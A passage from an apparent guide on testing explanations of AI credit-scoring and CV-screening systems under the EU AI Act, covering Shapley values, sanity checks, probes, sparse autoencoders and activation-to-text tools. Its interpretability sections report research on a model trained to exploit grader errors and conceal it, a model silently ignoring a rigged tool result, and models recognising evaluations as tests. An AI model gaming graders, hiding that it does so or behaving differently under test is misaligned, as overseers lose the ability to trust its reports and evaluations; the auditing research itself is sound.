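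The loan test has this weakness too. It fills the gaps with values from the same reference applicant used to calculate the Shapley values, which gives the Shapley values an advantage. A provider should repeat the test with other replacement values, including some from real applicants, and report all the results.

### Repeating the explanation

Explanation methods that rely on random samples can give the same person a different explanation each time they are run. Patel (2026) measured this in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, using a model that predicts from US census data whether someone earns more than 50,000 dollars. Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people several times without changing the model. Between two runs, age's share of the total attribution typically moved by 0.09 percentage points with Kernel SHAP and by 0.44 points with LIME. The two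 methods used different numbers of samples, so this doesn't settle which varies less for the same amount of computation.

Patel recommends comparing every other change with the variation between repeated runs. He then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, using three to ten bands. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45% to 94% of people, depending on the bands, the class stayed the same while the SHAP value for age changed by more than almost all the differences between repeated runs.

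The change was small in absolute terms and seems larger because it is compared with a very small amount. With three equally wide age bands, the typical change was about 0.02 on a probability scale, and with ten it was about 0.001. The three most important inputs typically stayed the same, so a letter listing three reasons would rarely have changed, but a letter giving age's exact share might have. Some change in the explanation was also correct, because the model received a different age.

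Different explanations for near-identical applicants are not always errors, because a faithful explanation has to change abruptly wherever the model does, for instance at a threshold for time at address. A lender testing such applicants should therefore look for pairs whose explanations differ even though their scores are almost the same.

In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) compared explanations for similar borrowers, using a model built from 32,581 loan applications. They sorted 100 applicants into five groups and found that the attributions within a group varied by more than their average. This is weak evidence of instability, because people in such broad groups can differ a lot. Income also pushed the predicted risk one way for 53% of applicants and the other way for the rest. Some of this is reasonable, because the same income can be ample for a small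 loan and too low for a large one, but it means a lender can't use one standard sentence about income for everybody.

### Randomising the model

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. If an explanation describes what a model has learned, it should change when someone destroys that learning. The researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the heat maps before and after. In a second test, they shuffled the labels in the training data, trained a new network to memorise them, and compared its heat maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

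"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested whether the heat maps used to explain an image model change when the model's layers are randomised. Plain gradients and GradCAM, which marks broad regions of an image, passed. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produced almost the same heat map however many layers were randomised. Its heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training, so a developer can't use them to find faults in a model.

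The result for integrated gradients depended on the measure used. After several blocks of the network had been randomised, the outline of a bird was still visible, so someone comparing the images by eye would have missed that the signs of the attributions had changed and that the rank correlation with the original had fallen to zero almost immediately.

Explanations can be just as misleading for tabular data. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports that, on a breast cancer dataset, SHAP charts for a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from charts for the same type of classifier trained on random labels. A lender can run this check by shuffling the repayment labels of past borrowers, retraining the model, and comparing the two models' signed attributions numerically.

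Failing the test is not always conclusive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that the result depends on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when the images contained several objects and only one of them determined the label. Passing also does little to prove that an explanation is accurate, since the explanation can change along with the model and still identify the wrong inputs.

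### Comparing methods

Another check is to explain the same decision with several methods. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 of them had often found that methods disagreed. The interviewees cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs ranked highest, in what order, and whether each raised or lowered the output.

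Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the fraction of the top k inputs that two methods share. Stricter versions also require the same rank, the same sign or both. In the loan example, SHAP and LIME agree fully on all of these, but full agreement is easy to reach with only three inputs.

The researchers compared six explanation methods on four datasets. For a neural network that used seven facts to predict defendants' risk labels from COMPAS, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for several defendants. Agreement was generally lower on a credit dataset with 20 inputs. For a model that classified news articles, most pairs matched on fewer than 10% of the top words when a word had to hold the same rank in both lists. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90 when they scored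 whole patches, but the correlation between integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of an image, was 0.001 when they scored single pixels.

More recent results for credit are similar. Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their ten most important inputs across the applicants they explained, but only one of the top three. Home ownership ranked first in LIME and eleventh in SHAP. Their system averaged the two sets of scores, but they later considered this a mistake because averaging conflicting rankings doesn't produce a consensus.

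Two explanation methods can give conflicting results without either being wrong. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output, define the inputs the same way, and treat missing facts alike, and then rerunning each with a larger sample. The methods really disagree only if their results still conflict after these steps.

Agreement between explanation methods is also weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because two methods can share a flaw. Developers can even train a network to produce such agreement. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) does this by making consensus one of the network's training goals.

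### Checking the written reasons

A written explanation can be wrong even when the attributions behind it are correct. Pratama and Tseng gave their attributions to a small language model, which wrote a short explanation for a loan officer. In one case, a borrower with an income of 92,000 dollars had asked to borrow the same amount, and the scoring model estimated a 94% risk of default. The explanation omitted the size of the loan, which was by far the largest factor. It listed the borrower's age, income and business plans as reasons for the high risk, although all three had lowered the risk according to the attributions.

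This is a single case, and the language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so it is not evidence of how often current models make such mistakes. The checks that Pratama and Tseng propose are worth running on any system, because software can do them automatically. Every reason in the text must come from the supplied list, its direction must match the sign of the attribution, and the text must include the largest factor. If a text fails, the lender can send a fixed template instead.

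### Choosing the reference applicant

An explanation can pass all these tests and still depend on a choice the applicant never sees, such as which reference applicant she is compared with. The table shows her Shapley values for three different reference applicants, with the model and her score of 0.34 unchanged.

| Reference applicant | Reference score | Income | Missed payments | Time at address |
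|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 euros, no missed payments, 60 months | 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 1,600 euros, no missed payments, 60 months | 0.60 | 0 | −0.18 | −0.08 |
| 3,000 euros, two missed payments, 60 months | 0.55 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.11 |

If the reference applicant has the same income as she does, income no longer appears among the reasons, although a higher income would still raise her score. If the reference applicant has also missed two payments, her missed payments no longer appear either, and her recent move becomes the main reason. None of the rows contains an error, but the second explains why she scored lower than someone with the same income, which is probably not what she asked.

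Methods that average over many reference people have the same problem. In an artificial example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues explained one person's result twice, first using only her own group as the reference data and then using everybody. Almost all the credit moved from one input to the other. If the reference group consists of people like the applicant, the explanation hides whatever they have in common, which may be what a discrimination claim is about.

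The AI Act doesn't assign the choice of reference to anyone. The provider understands the method and the lender knows its applicants, so it makes sense for the provider to propose a default and the lender to approve it for its own customers. They should settle it before the first refusal and apply it to everyone. Ideally, someone who doesn't have to defend individual refusals would sign it off. A refused applicant wants to know what separates her from the people the lender accepted, so they are a natural reference for her.

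Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state the reference values, or the data behind them and the number of samples. They consider dependence on a reference a fault only if researchers present their result as the only correct one or don't disclose the dependence. A lender's record should also include why it chose those values and the results under at least one alternative. An authority can then see which reasons stay the same when the reference values change.

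### Explanations between opposed parties

Bordt and colleagues think this kind of disclosure does not go far enough. Writing about the GDPR and the draft AI Act, they argue that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable whenever the person giving the explanation and the person receiving it want different things.

Their argument starts from incentives. An engineer debugging a model wants the most revealing explanation. A lender that has refused an applicant a loan knows she may use its explanation against it, so it has reason to prefer one she can't contest. Parties to many disputes have similar incentives, but the lender's interests partly align with the applicant's. It loses business by refusing people who would repay, and its staff need accurate explanations to notice when that happens.

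They next argue, convincingly, that an explanation serves its legal purposes only if it is true. An applicant can't use false reasons to challenge a decision or improve her chances next time, and she has no good grounds to trust them.

The most contested step is the claim that a complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Each explanation method describes a different property of the model, and nothing in the model makes one of them the correct explanation. The three sets of Shapley values above support this. Explanations can still be true, though, since anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual. Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person in a credit dataset with 20 inputs. All of them may be correct, which leaves the lender with the power to choose which to send.

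That discretion is the core of their case. The lender chooses the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. On a diabetes dataset, two models agreed on 94% of their predictions, yet SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals for one model also worked for another. Developers can also manipulate explanations to hide a model's discrimination. One reply is that the law often handles discretion by fixing a convention. Accounting rules prescribe how companies may value their assets, even though no single valuation is the true one. A regulator or a standard could likewise fix the method and the reference data for credit scoring. Lenders could then no longer choose whichever explanation suited them, but they could still choose the model.

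Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner needs to query the model to test its explanations, and that an examiner who can do that should ignore the explanations and test the model for discrimination directly. This is good advice for an authority, but it doesn't help the applicant, who can't query the model and may only need to find an error in her own data.

The argument is therefore a strong reason not to treat a feature attribution as proof that a refusal was justified, but a much weaker reason to reject specific statements that an outsider can verify. Bordt and colleagues concede that post-hoc explanations are useful when the parties share a goal. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but knew of no research that tested this between parties with opposing goals.

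### Whether explanations help staff

Article 14 is meant to let staff interpret a score correctly, avoid relying on it too much, and overrule it when it is wrong. Even an accurate explanation may not achieve this. Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible, and the same standard suits a tool for loan officers.

Explanations may not automatically improve decisions. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting and correcting the model's mistakes. The experiment tested readable models rather than post-hoc explanations, but it concerned the ability that Article 14 is supposed to protect. Krishna and colleagues also cite work by Kaur and colleagues showing that data scientists didn't understand interpretability tools well and couldn't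 use them effectively to find faults.

Their own online study is consistent with this. They showed 25 people from universities and companies, most of whom had used such methods, pairs of explanations for the same COMPAS prediction. In 68% of responses, participants thought that the two mostly or completely disagreed. Asked how they resolved such conflicts, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they had no answer in 86% of responses. The study was small and measured which explanation people trusted, not whether they made better decisions. Still, if specialists choose between explanations by habit, loan officers are unlikely to do better without guidance.

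A provider can measure the effect on its own customers' staff. It could prepare applications, plant data errors in some of them, and give half the staff only the scores and the other half the scores with explanations. Suppose each group reviews 200 applications, and 40 of them have a wrong score that staff should overrule. These figures are invented:

| | Scores only | Scores and explanations |
|---|---|---|
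| Wrong scores overruled | 16 of 40 | 10 of 40 |
| Correct scores overruled | 16 of 160 | 4 of 160 |
| Correct decisions in total | 160 of 200 | 166 of 200 |

With explanations, total accuracy rises from 80% to 83%, but staff catch fewer of the model's mistakes. They are more accurate because they agree with the model more often, which is the over-reliance that Article 14 warns about. A provider that reported only total accuracy could call the explanations a success, so it has to report separately how often staff overrule the model when it is wrong and when it is right.

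Asking staff whether they like the explanations is no substitute for testing whether the explanations are accurate and useful. Pratama and Tseng cite studies in which readers preferred explanations written by a language model to tables of attributions, and point out that fluent writing makes a wrong explanation more persuasive.

### The test record

Annex IV requires test reports, but the Act has no template for testing explanations. Sarpong and Commey's checklist for researchers covers the method and its assumptions, and a provider can extend it to cover the people who use the results. For the loan model, the record might contain:

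| Entry | What the provider records |
|---|---|
| Subject | Model version, the output explained (the score, not the decision), and the definition of each input |
| Method | Name and software version, treatment of missing facts, exact or estimated values, sample size and random seeds |
| Reference | Values or source data, reason for the choice, who approved it and when, results with an alternative |
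| Removal | Change in score compared with random order, for each replacement value tried |
| Stability | Variation between repeated runs, and pairs of applicants with similar scores but different reasons |
| Randomisation | Difference from the explanations of a model trained on shuffled labels |
| Agreement | Shared top inputs, order and signs compared with a second method, and the cause of any conflict |
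| Wording | Share of letters with a missing main reason, an unsupported reason or a reversed direction |
| Staff trial | Number of staff and cases, and how often they overruled wrong and correct scores, with and without explanations |
| Failures | Known cases where the explanation misleads, and what the provider did about them |

The provider should set its pass marks before running the tests and keep any failures in the record. Pratama and Tseng did this for their scoring model. They required a calibration error below 0.05, so that predicted risks would closely match actual default rates, and they published the result of 0.117 even though it missed that mark. A lender that knows this can warn its staff not to read the scores as exact probabilities.

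The record also needs new test results whenever the provider retrains the model, because the old results may no longer apply to its explanations even if its accuracy is unchanged.

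## Reverse-engineering a neural network from its weights

Most of the explanation methods described so far don't require access to a model's internals. A developer who has a neural network's weights can also study the numbers it computes between input and output, and try to work out the procedure behind them.

These methods apply only to neural networks. The tree-based models that tend to do best on loan data have no internal activity of this kind. The methods would be useful to a lender that scored applicants with a neural network or used a language model to read their documents.

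### Addition modulo 113

The most complete success so far involves the modular addition described earlier. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer on a version with the numbers 0 to 112, so that 60 plus 70 makes 17. The network had a single layer, with 512 neurons and four attention heads, which move information between positions in the input. The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

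They found that the network turns addition into rotation. Given a and b, it does the following:

1. It converts each number into an angle, wa or wb, and stores the angle's sine and cosine. Here w = 2πk/113, and k is a whole number that sets how fast the angle turns.
2. It combines the two angles with school trigonometry: cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a matching formula for the sine.
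3. For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.
4. It repeats this for several values of k, adds up the results, and the answer with the highest total wins.

The main network used five values of k, which the researchers call key frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. One frequency would have been too few to separate the right answer clearly from the wrong ones. For 60 plus 70, k = 14 alone gives the right answer, 17, a score of 1 and the wrong answer 25 a score of 0.998. If all five frequencies count equally, 17 scores 5 in total and 25 scores about 1.4.

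Nobody had designed this procedure, so the researchers needed evidence that the network really followed it. They offered four kinds:

- The weights and internal activity rise and fall in regular waves as the input numbers increase.
- The weights that turn neuron activity into answers consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each key frequency. Reading those patterns off the neurons gives the predicted sines and cosines of a + b, with 93% to 98% of the variance explained.
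- A simple formula with a single frequency describes most of the neurons. For 433 of the 512, it explains over 85% of the variance.
- Changing the network has the effects that the procedure predicts.

The interventions are the most persuasive evidence. When the researchers replaced the activity of those 433 neurons with the formula's values, accuracy stayed the same and the loss, a measure of error, rose by 3%. Removing everything except the key frequencies from the outputs cut the loss by 70%, so the part they had not explained was mostly noise. When they blocked the ten patterns, the network did worse than random guessing.

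The network soon got every training pair right but kept failing on new pairs until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on those jumped. Nanda and colleagues measured how much the network relied on the key frequencies during training, and found that the rotation method had started to form after about 1,400 passes, which accuracy tests had not revealed.

This was a favourable case, because the task has a known right answer and the researchers could run every possible input. They still needed what they call significant manual effort. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) reports that a different type of network uses the same method. But *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts that changing the training settings produced different circuits for the same task, and proposes a more abstract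 algorithm that they share. A mechanism that a provider has documented may therefore change when the network is retrained.

### Tools for larger networks

Nobody has done the same for a large language model. Researchers use tools that answer narrower questions.

| Method | What it yields | Share accounted for in one case | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Whether internal activity carries a given fact | 93% to 98% of variance (addition network) | The network may not use the fact |
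| Activation patching | Which components affect an output | 87% of a preference between two names | The result depends on the inputs compared |
| Sparse autoencoder | A list of concepts present in the activity | At least 65% of variance | Some concepts never appear in the list |
| Attribution graph | The chain of concepts behind one output | Satisfying for about a quarter of prompts | Much of the computation stays out of view |
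| Activation-to-text tool | A description in words | 60% to 80% of variance | Invented details |

The percentages are not comparable. Most measure how well a tool reproduces internal numbers, but the one for patching measures behaviour, and the one for attribution graphs is the researchers' own judgement.

### Probes

A probe is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. Suppose the lender's scoring model is a neural network, and the lender wants to know whether it infers applicants' ages, which are not among its inputs. The lender runs the network on past applications, records the activity at one layer, and trains a probe to predict each applicant's age from it. If the probe predicts age well for applicants outside its training data, that layer carries information about age.

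Even if the probe succeeds, the network may not use age. Time at an address tends to rise with age, so the probe could succeed just because the layer contains that input. The lender can train a second probe on the three inputs alone, but even if the first probe did better, that would only show that the layer holds the information in a form that is easier for a probe to use.

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) lists mistaking correlation for causation as the typical pitfall of probing, and recommends following a probe with an intervention. The researchers who studied the addition network did this by reading the sines and cosines off the neurons, then blocking the same patterns, which made the network fail. Their result is stronger than an ordinary probe's because they had also taken the patterns from the network's own weights instead of training a probe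 to find them.

### Activation patching

Activation patching is an intervention of this kind. The developer runs the network on two inputs, copies the activity of one component from the first run into the second, and records how the output changes. Lan and colleagues give the usual score for a component k:

Δ(k) = F(second input, with k's activity from the first) − F(second input)

F is some measure of the output. In the loan example, suppose the lender patches one neuron by copying its activity from the reference applicant's run into the refused applicant's, and her score rises from 0.34 to 0.40. This 0.06 increase equals the extra deduction for having both missed payments and a recent move. If patching the same neuron doesn't change the scores of people with only one of those problems, the lender has probably found where the network makes the deduction.

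Researchers use patching to look for circuits, sets of components that together produce a behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) studies how GPT-2 small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The researchers found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. On its own, this circuit reproduced 87% of the full model's preference for "Mary" over "John". However, the behaviour is very narrow, since all the test sentences followed a few templates.

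Choices made in applying the method can change the result. A badly chosen second input can push the activity into a state that never occurs in normal use, making a component look important when it isn't. According to Lan and colleagues, measuring the output as probabilities instead of raw scores can change which components rank highest. They also mention a further check, that each component in a proposed circuit must be necessary, so leaving any one out should make the circuit match the model less well.

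### Sparse autoencoders

Probing and patching require an investigator to have something in mind to look for. An alternative is to examine the neurons one by one and note what each responds to, but many seem to respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example, which Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network that needs to represent more concepts than it has neurons stores them as overlapping combinations of neurons.

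A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate these combinations. It rewrites the activity h at one layer as a sum:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a fixed pattern of activity called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. The dictionary may hold millions of features, but training penalises using many at once. A person or a language model then reads the texts that activate a feature most and names the feature.

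*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., 2024) applied the method to the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in English text, in text in other languages, and in images. On average, fewer than 300 features were active at a time, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance in the layer's activity.

A feature's name can be broader than what the feature detects. Lan and colleagues warn that a feature may not respond to some cases of the concept it supposedly represents, because a more specific feature has absorbed them. For example, a feature called "missed payments" might not respond to missed mortgage payments if a more specific feature responds to them instead.

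In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) gave sparse autoencoders a harder test. Other researchers had deliberately trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed errors in the software that graded its answers, and to conceal that it did so. For example, the software supposedly gave higher scores to recipes containing chocolate. AI agents then had to find the root cause of the model's odd behaviour. The autoencoder supplied features for individual quirks, including chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting the grader, and it did not reliably improve the agents' success. In earlier work, agents had succeeded when the autoencoder's training data included the documents that had taught the model about the errors. The autoencoder may have helped those agents mainly by letting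 them search the documents.

### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph estimates, for one prompt and one output, how strongly each feature affects the others and the final result, which a list of active features does not show. Building one from ordinary autoencoder features is difficult. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, explain that each feature typically combines a very large number of neurons, so the circuits can become too large to study. They trained a sparse substitute for the layers that cause this problem and traced the connections through the substitute.

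Anthropic extended this approach in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" were active before it wrote any of the second line. The researchers found the graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues later used a graph to explain a more troubling result. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and told it to use a calculation tool, which they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. In the graph, a feature for "ends in 91" was already active across the original question and had more influence on the reply than the feature for the tool's result. The model had worked out the answer before the tool ran. An auditor reading only the reply would have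 assumed that 491 came from the tool.

### Translating activity into text

The newest tools describe internal activity in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call theirs a natural language autoencoder. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives the activity at a single point in a text and writes a description of a few hundred words at most. The other receives only the description and tries to recreate the activity. Training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. The measure of success is:

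share of variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance from the mean activity)

A tool that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The finished tools scored 0.6 to 0.8. Rewording the descriptions or translating them into French lowered their scores only slightly, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.

Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to a prompt written in English. The language appeared in the tool's descriptions long before it appeared in the reply, and the descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a non-native speaker. The team therefore looked for and found training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

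The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, the tool named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more reliable than names or quotations, and a claim is more likely to be true if it recurs at neighbouring points in the text. But the researchers could establish this only for claims about the text, because they had no comparable way to check claims about the model's reasoning.

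The researchers therefore tested indirectly whether the tool can detect that a model is treating a situation as a test. On 10 of 16 evaluations, they found signs of this in more than 5% of the transcripts. On seven of those ten, the model never wrote anything suggesting it. In ordinary coding sessions the rate was 4% (two of 50 transcripts), and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The tool also missed cases in a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, where it found fewer signs than the model's written reasoning contained. Part of the reason is that the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response, but even right next to a written statement that the scenario was a test, the tool's descriptions did not mention it.

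Tools that need less computation are also appearing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved "lens" that reads out the concepts at each layer with a single linear calculation. They ask readers to treat the result as preliminary.

### Objections and replies

All of these tools leave a lot out, and how much this matters depends on what is missing. In the addition network, the unexplained remainder was noise, and removing it improved the results. In a language model, the missing 20% to 40% of variance could include a rare behaviour that matters more to a regulator than everything the tool describes. A high percentage of explained variance doesn't show whether the missing part matters, so the developer has to remove or replace that part and see what changes.

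Interpretability methods can also appear to reveal structure that is not there. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal methods can produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights. They compare the field with brain imaging in 2009, when researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a scanner and, because of a statistical error, obtained apparently significant brain activity. They propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a margin of error and explicit alternatives to test it against.

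Even a correct explanation may not be the only one that fits. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) enumerated the candidate explanations for very small networks that compute logical functions. It found that several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. This has already caused a dispute over networks that learn to combine permutations, which are reorderings of a list. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai et al., 2023) concluded that these networks represent each reordering as a matrix and multiply the matrices, much as the addition network combines rotations. Another team published a contradictory mechanism for the same kind of network. According to Lan and colleagues, both papers had passed peer review, and a third paper later found that each was partly right but that their experimental methods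 made them impossible to compare.

One reply is that people often don't need a unique explanation. If two accounts of a loan model agree that it deducts 0.06 for missed payments combined with a recent move, it may not matter which neurons they include. But if only one account says that the network infers age, the lender needs an experiment for which the two accounts predict different results. If it has no such experiment, it should record both accounts.

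The labour involved is a weaker objection to reverse-engineering than it used to be. In 2025 Anthropic estimated that a person needed several hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of a few dozen words. AI agents can now do some of this work, as they did in the test on the altered Haiku model. But they can also produce wrong explanations faster than people can check them, which makes the controls that Méloux and colleagues propose more important.

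It is much harder to show that a mechanism is absent. The altered Haiku model had learned to exploit its grader, but the sparse autoencoder had no feature for this behaviour. The activation-to-text tool revealed it, but not when the researchers applied the tool to a later layer. A lender that finds no feature for age therefore cannot conclude that its network ignores age. Black-box testing has the same weakness whenever nobody can try every input. Orgad and colleagues ask whether such testing alone can rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that only a particular trigger sets off. Using both approaches catches more than using either alone, but it still cannot prove that a mechanism is absent.

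### Practical use without full understanding

Leading research teams have responded to these problems by lowering their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now chooses problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measures its progress by experiment. Introducing a 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, the team's leader, Wiblin suggests that it would be a real help to identify 90% of the concepts a model is using, 90% of the time, if other methods filled the gaps.

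Anthropic's team followed a year later, with an update of 3 December 2026 that gives priority to work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Lindsey explains that models' written reasoning is becoming less complete, because newer models can solve more problems without writing out the steps. He also cites a growing need to investigate incidents in which a model did something it should not have. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools that translate a model's activity into text, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

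Some researchers think the field is giving up too soon on interpreting individual neurons. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. Almost no neurons in the last layer of an older image network were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data. His working hypothesis is that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Knowing what a neuron responds to is not enough to know what the network does with it. But if he is right, developers could study the network directly instead of using an imperfect substitute.

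Others object to judging the research by its immediate usefulness. One reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that nobody could have predicted the uses of Newton's or Darwin's work. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability will compare poorly with methods that need fewer resources and don't examine the model's internals. It also argues that activation-to-text tools serve neither purpose well, because they can invent the reasoning that someone wants to monitor.

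Comparison with simpler methods is a serious problem for interpretability research. Orgad and colleagues cite a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled a language model's output better than interpretability methods did. They still want researchers to make such comparisons and to specify who could act on a finding and how. By that standard, the language-switching case was a success. The details of the tool's descriptions were unreliable, but the descriptions helped the team find the faulty training data, which anyone could check.

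### Technical files and risk assessments

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has cited mortgage assessments as an example of where opacity is a legal obstacle, because the law requires lenders to explain their decisions. On the more modest reading of the AI Act, a provider can comply without reverse-engineering its model, though findings about the model's internal mechanisms can improve some of the documents the provider has to write.

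These findings fit most naturally under the "general logic" in Annex IV. If the lender's provider has located the extra deduction of 0.06 and confirmed it by patching, it can describe the deduction as something the network does, instead of inferring it from a pattern in the scores. This adds little for a model with three inputs, because eight queries had already revealed the combination. It helps more with a model that reads bank statements or letters, where nobody can try every input.

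Internal findings may be more valuable in a risk assessment. Article 9 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to identify its known and reasonably foreseeable risks. A probe or a feature can suggest a risk that nobody had thought to test for, such as a document reader inferring an applicant's nationality from her phrasing. The provider can then change the phrasing while keeping the facts the same, and measure the effect on the score. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks. If a model's internal activity indicates that it treats an evaluation as a test, good behaviour in that evaluation is weaker evidence of how the model will behave in use, and the developer should report this alongside the result.

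These methods seldom help the refused applicant, who wants to know which facts counted against her and whether they are correct. A counterfactual would help her dispute a missed payment, but learning that a certain neuron lowered her score by 0.06 would not. An internal finding is relevant to her when her complaint is about the mechanism itself. If the network did infer her nationality and lower her score because of it, a list of her declared inputs would omit the real reason.

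### Making the findings auditable

An authority that receives a claim about a network's internal steps needs a way to judge it. Lan and colleagues argue that the field has no agreed standard for this and propose building one in public. Researchers would post replications, failed attempts and criticisms on a shared platform, where anyone could add to them after a paper was published. Experts would turn recurring lessons into guidelines, and a tracking system would link each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as GRADE, which medical researchers use to rate the certainty of evidence.

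The platform is still only a proposal, and it suits published research better than a confidential product, because outsiders cannot replicate an experiment on weights they don't have. But a provider can already apply the checks that Lan and colleagues list. For each internal finding, it could add to its test record:

- the layer and the inputs it studied, including how it chose them;
- the result of running the same method on a network with random weights;
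- the intervention that tested the claim, and whether the result held for other inputs and another measure of the output;
- the share of the behaviour that the finding accounts for, and what happened when the provider removed the rest;
- the other explanations it considered.

Lan and colleagues caution that a study can meet every guideline and still be wrong, and that nobody should rely on an audit system before researchers have tested it in practice. Until then, a provider should also keep the code and the exact version of the model, so that an examiner with lawful access can repeat the experiment.

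## Explaining a system built on a closed language model

Studying a network's internal activity requires its weights, and many firms that sell AI products don't have them. For example, a hypothetical firm makes a CV-screening tool and sells it to employers. The tool sends each CV and the job advert to a large language model through the model developer's API. The model returns a recommendation to invite or reject the candidate, with a paragraph of reasons, and the employer's recruiters act on the recommendation.

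The firm never sees the model's weights or training data. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the firm may get only a summary of that text, or nothing.

### Why the firm owes the explanation

Point 4(a) of Annex III covers systems that filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so the tool is high-risk. The firm is the provider because it develops the tool and sells it under its own name, even though another company built the part that reads the CVs. From 2 December 2027, providers of new tools of this kind must prepare technical documentation, give employers instructions, and ensure that recruiters can interpret the recommendations correctly.

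Point 2(a) of Annex IV requires the provider to describe any pre-trained systems or tools it took from third parties and how it used or modified them. Point 2(b) also requires it to describe what the system "is designed to optimise for". The provider can do that for its own instructions and filters, but not for the underlying model.

An employer can become a provider without writing any software. If its recruiters start ranking applicants with a general-purpose chatbot, the employer has changed the chatbot's intended purpose to a high-risk one and becomes the provider under Article 25(1)(c). The chatbot's original provider must then help the employer. According to Osborne Clarke's markup of the amended Act, this includes supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted technical access for testing. The original provider does not have this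 duty if it has clearly specified that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and a sentence in its terms of use might be enough.

### What the model's developer must hand over

Article 53(1)(b) requires developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that want to build on those models. The documentation must give the firms "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to comply with their own obligations under the Act. The duty already applies, but developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

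The second of these aims is broad. The firm has to make its tool's output interpretable, so it could argue that it needs the developer's test results on CVs, or the full reasoning text. But the duty is without prejudice to trade secrets and confidential business information, and the minimum contents in Annex XII are modest:

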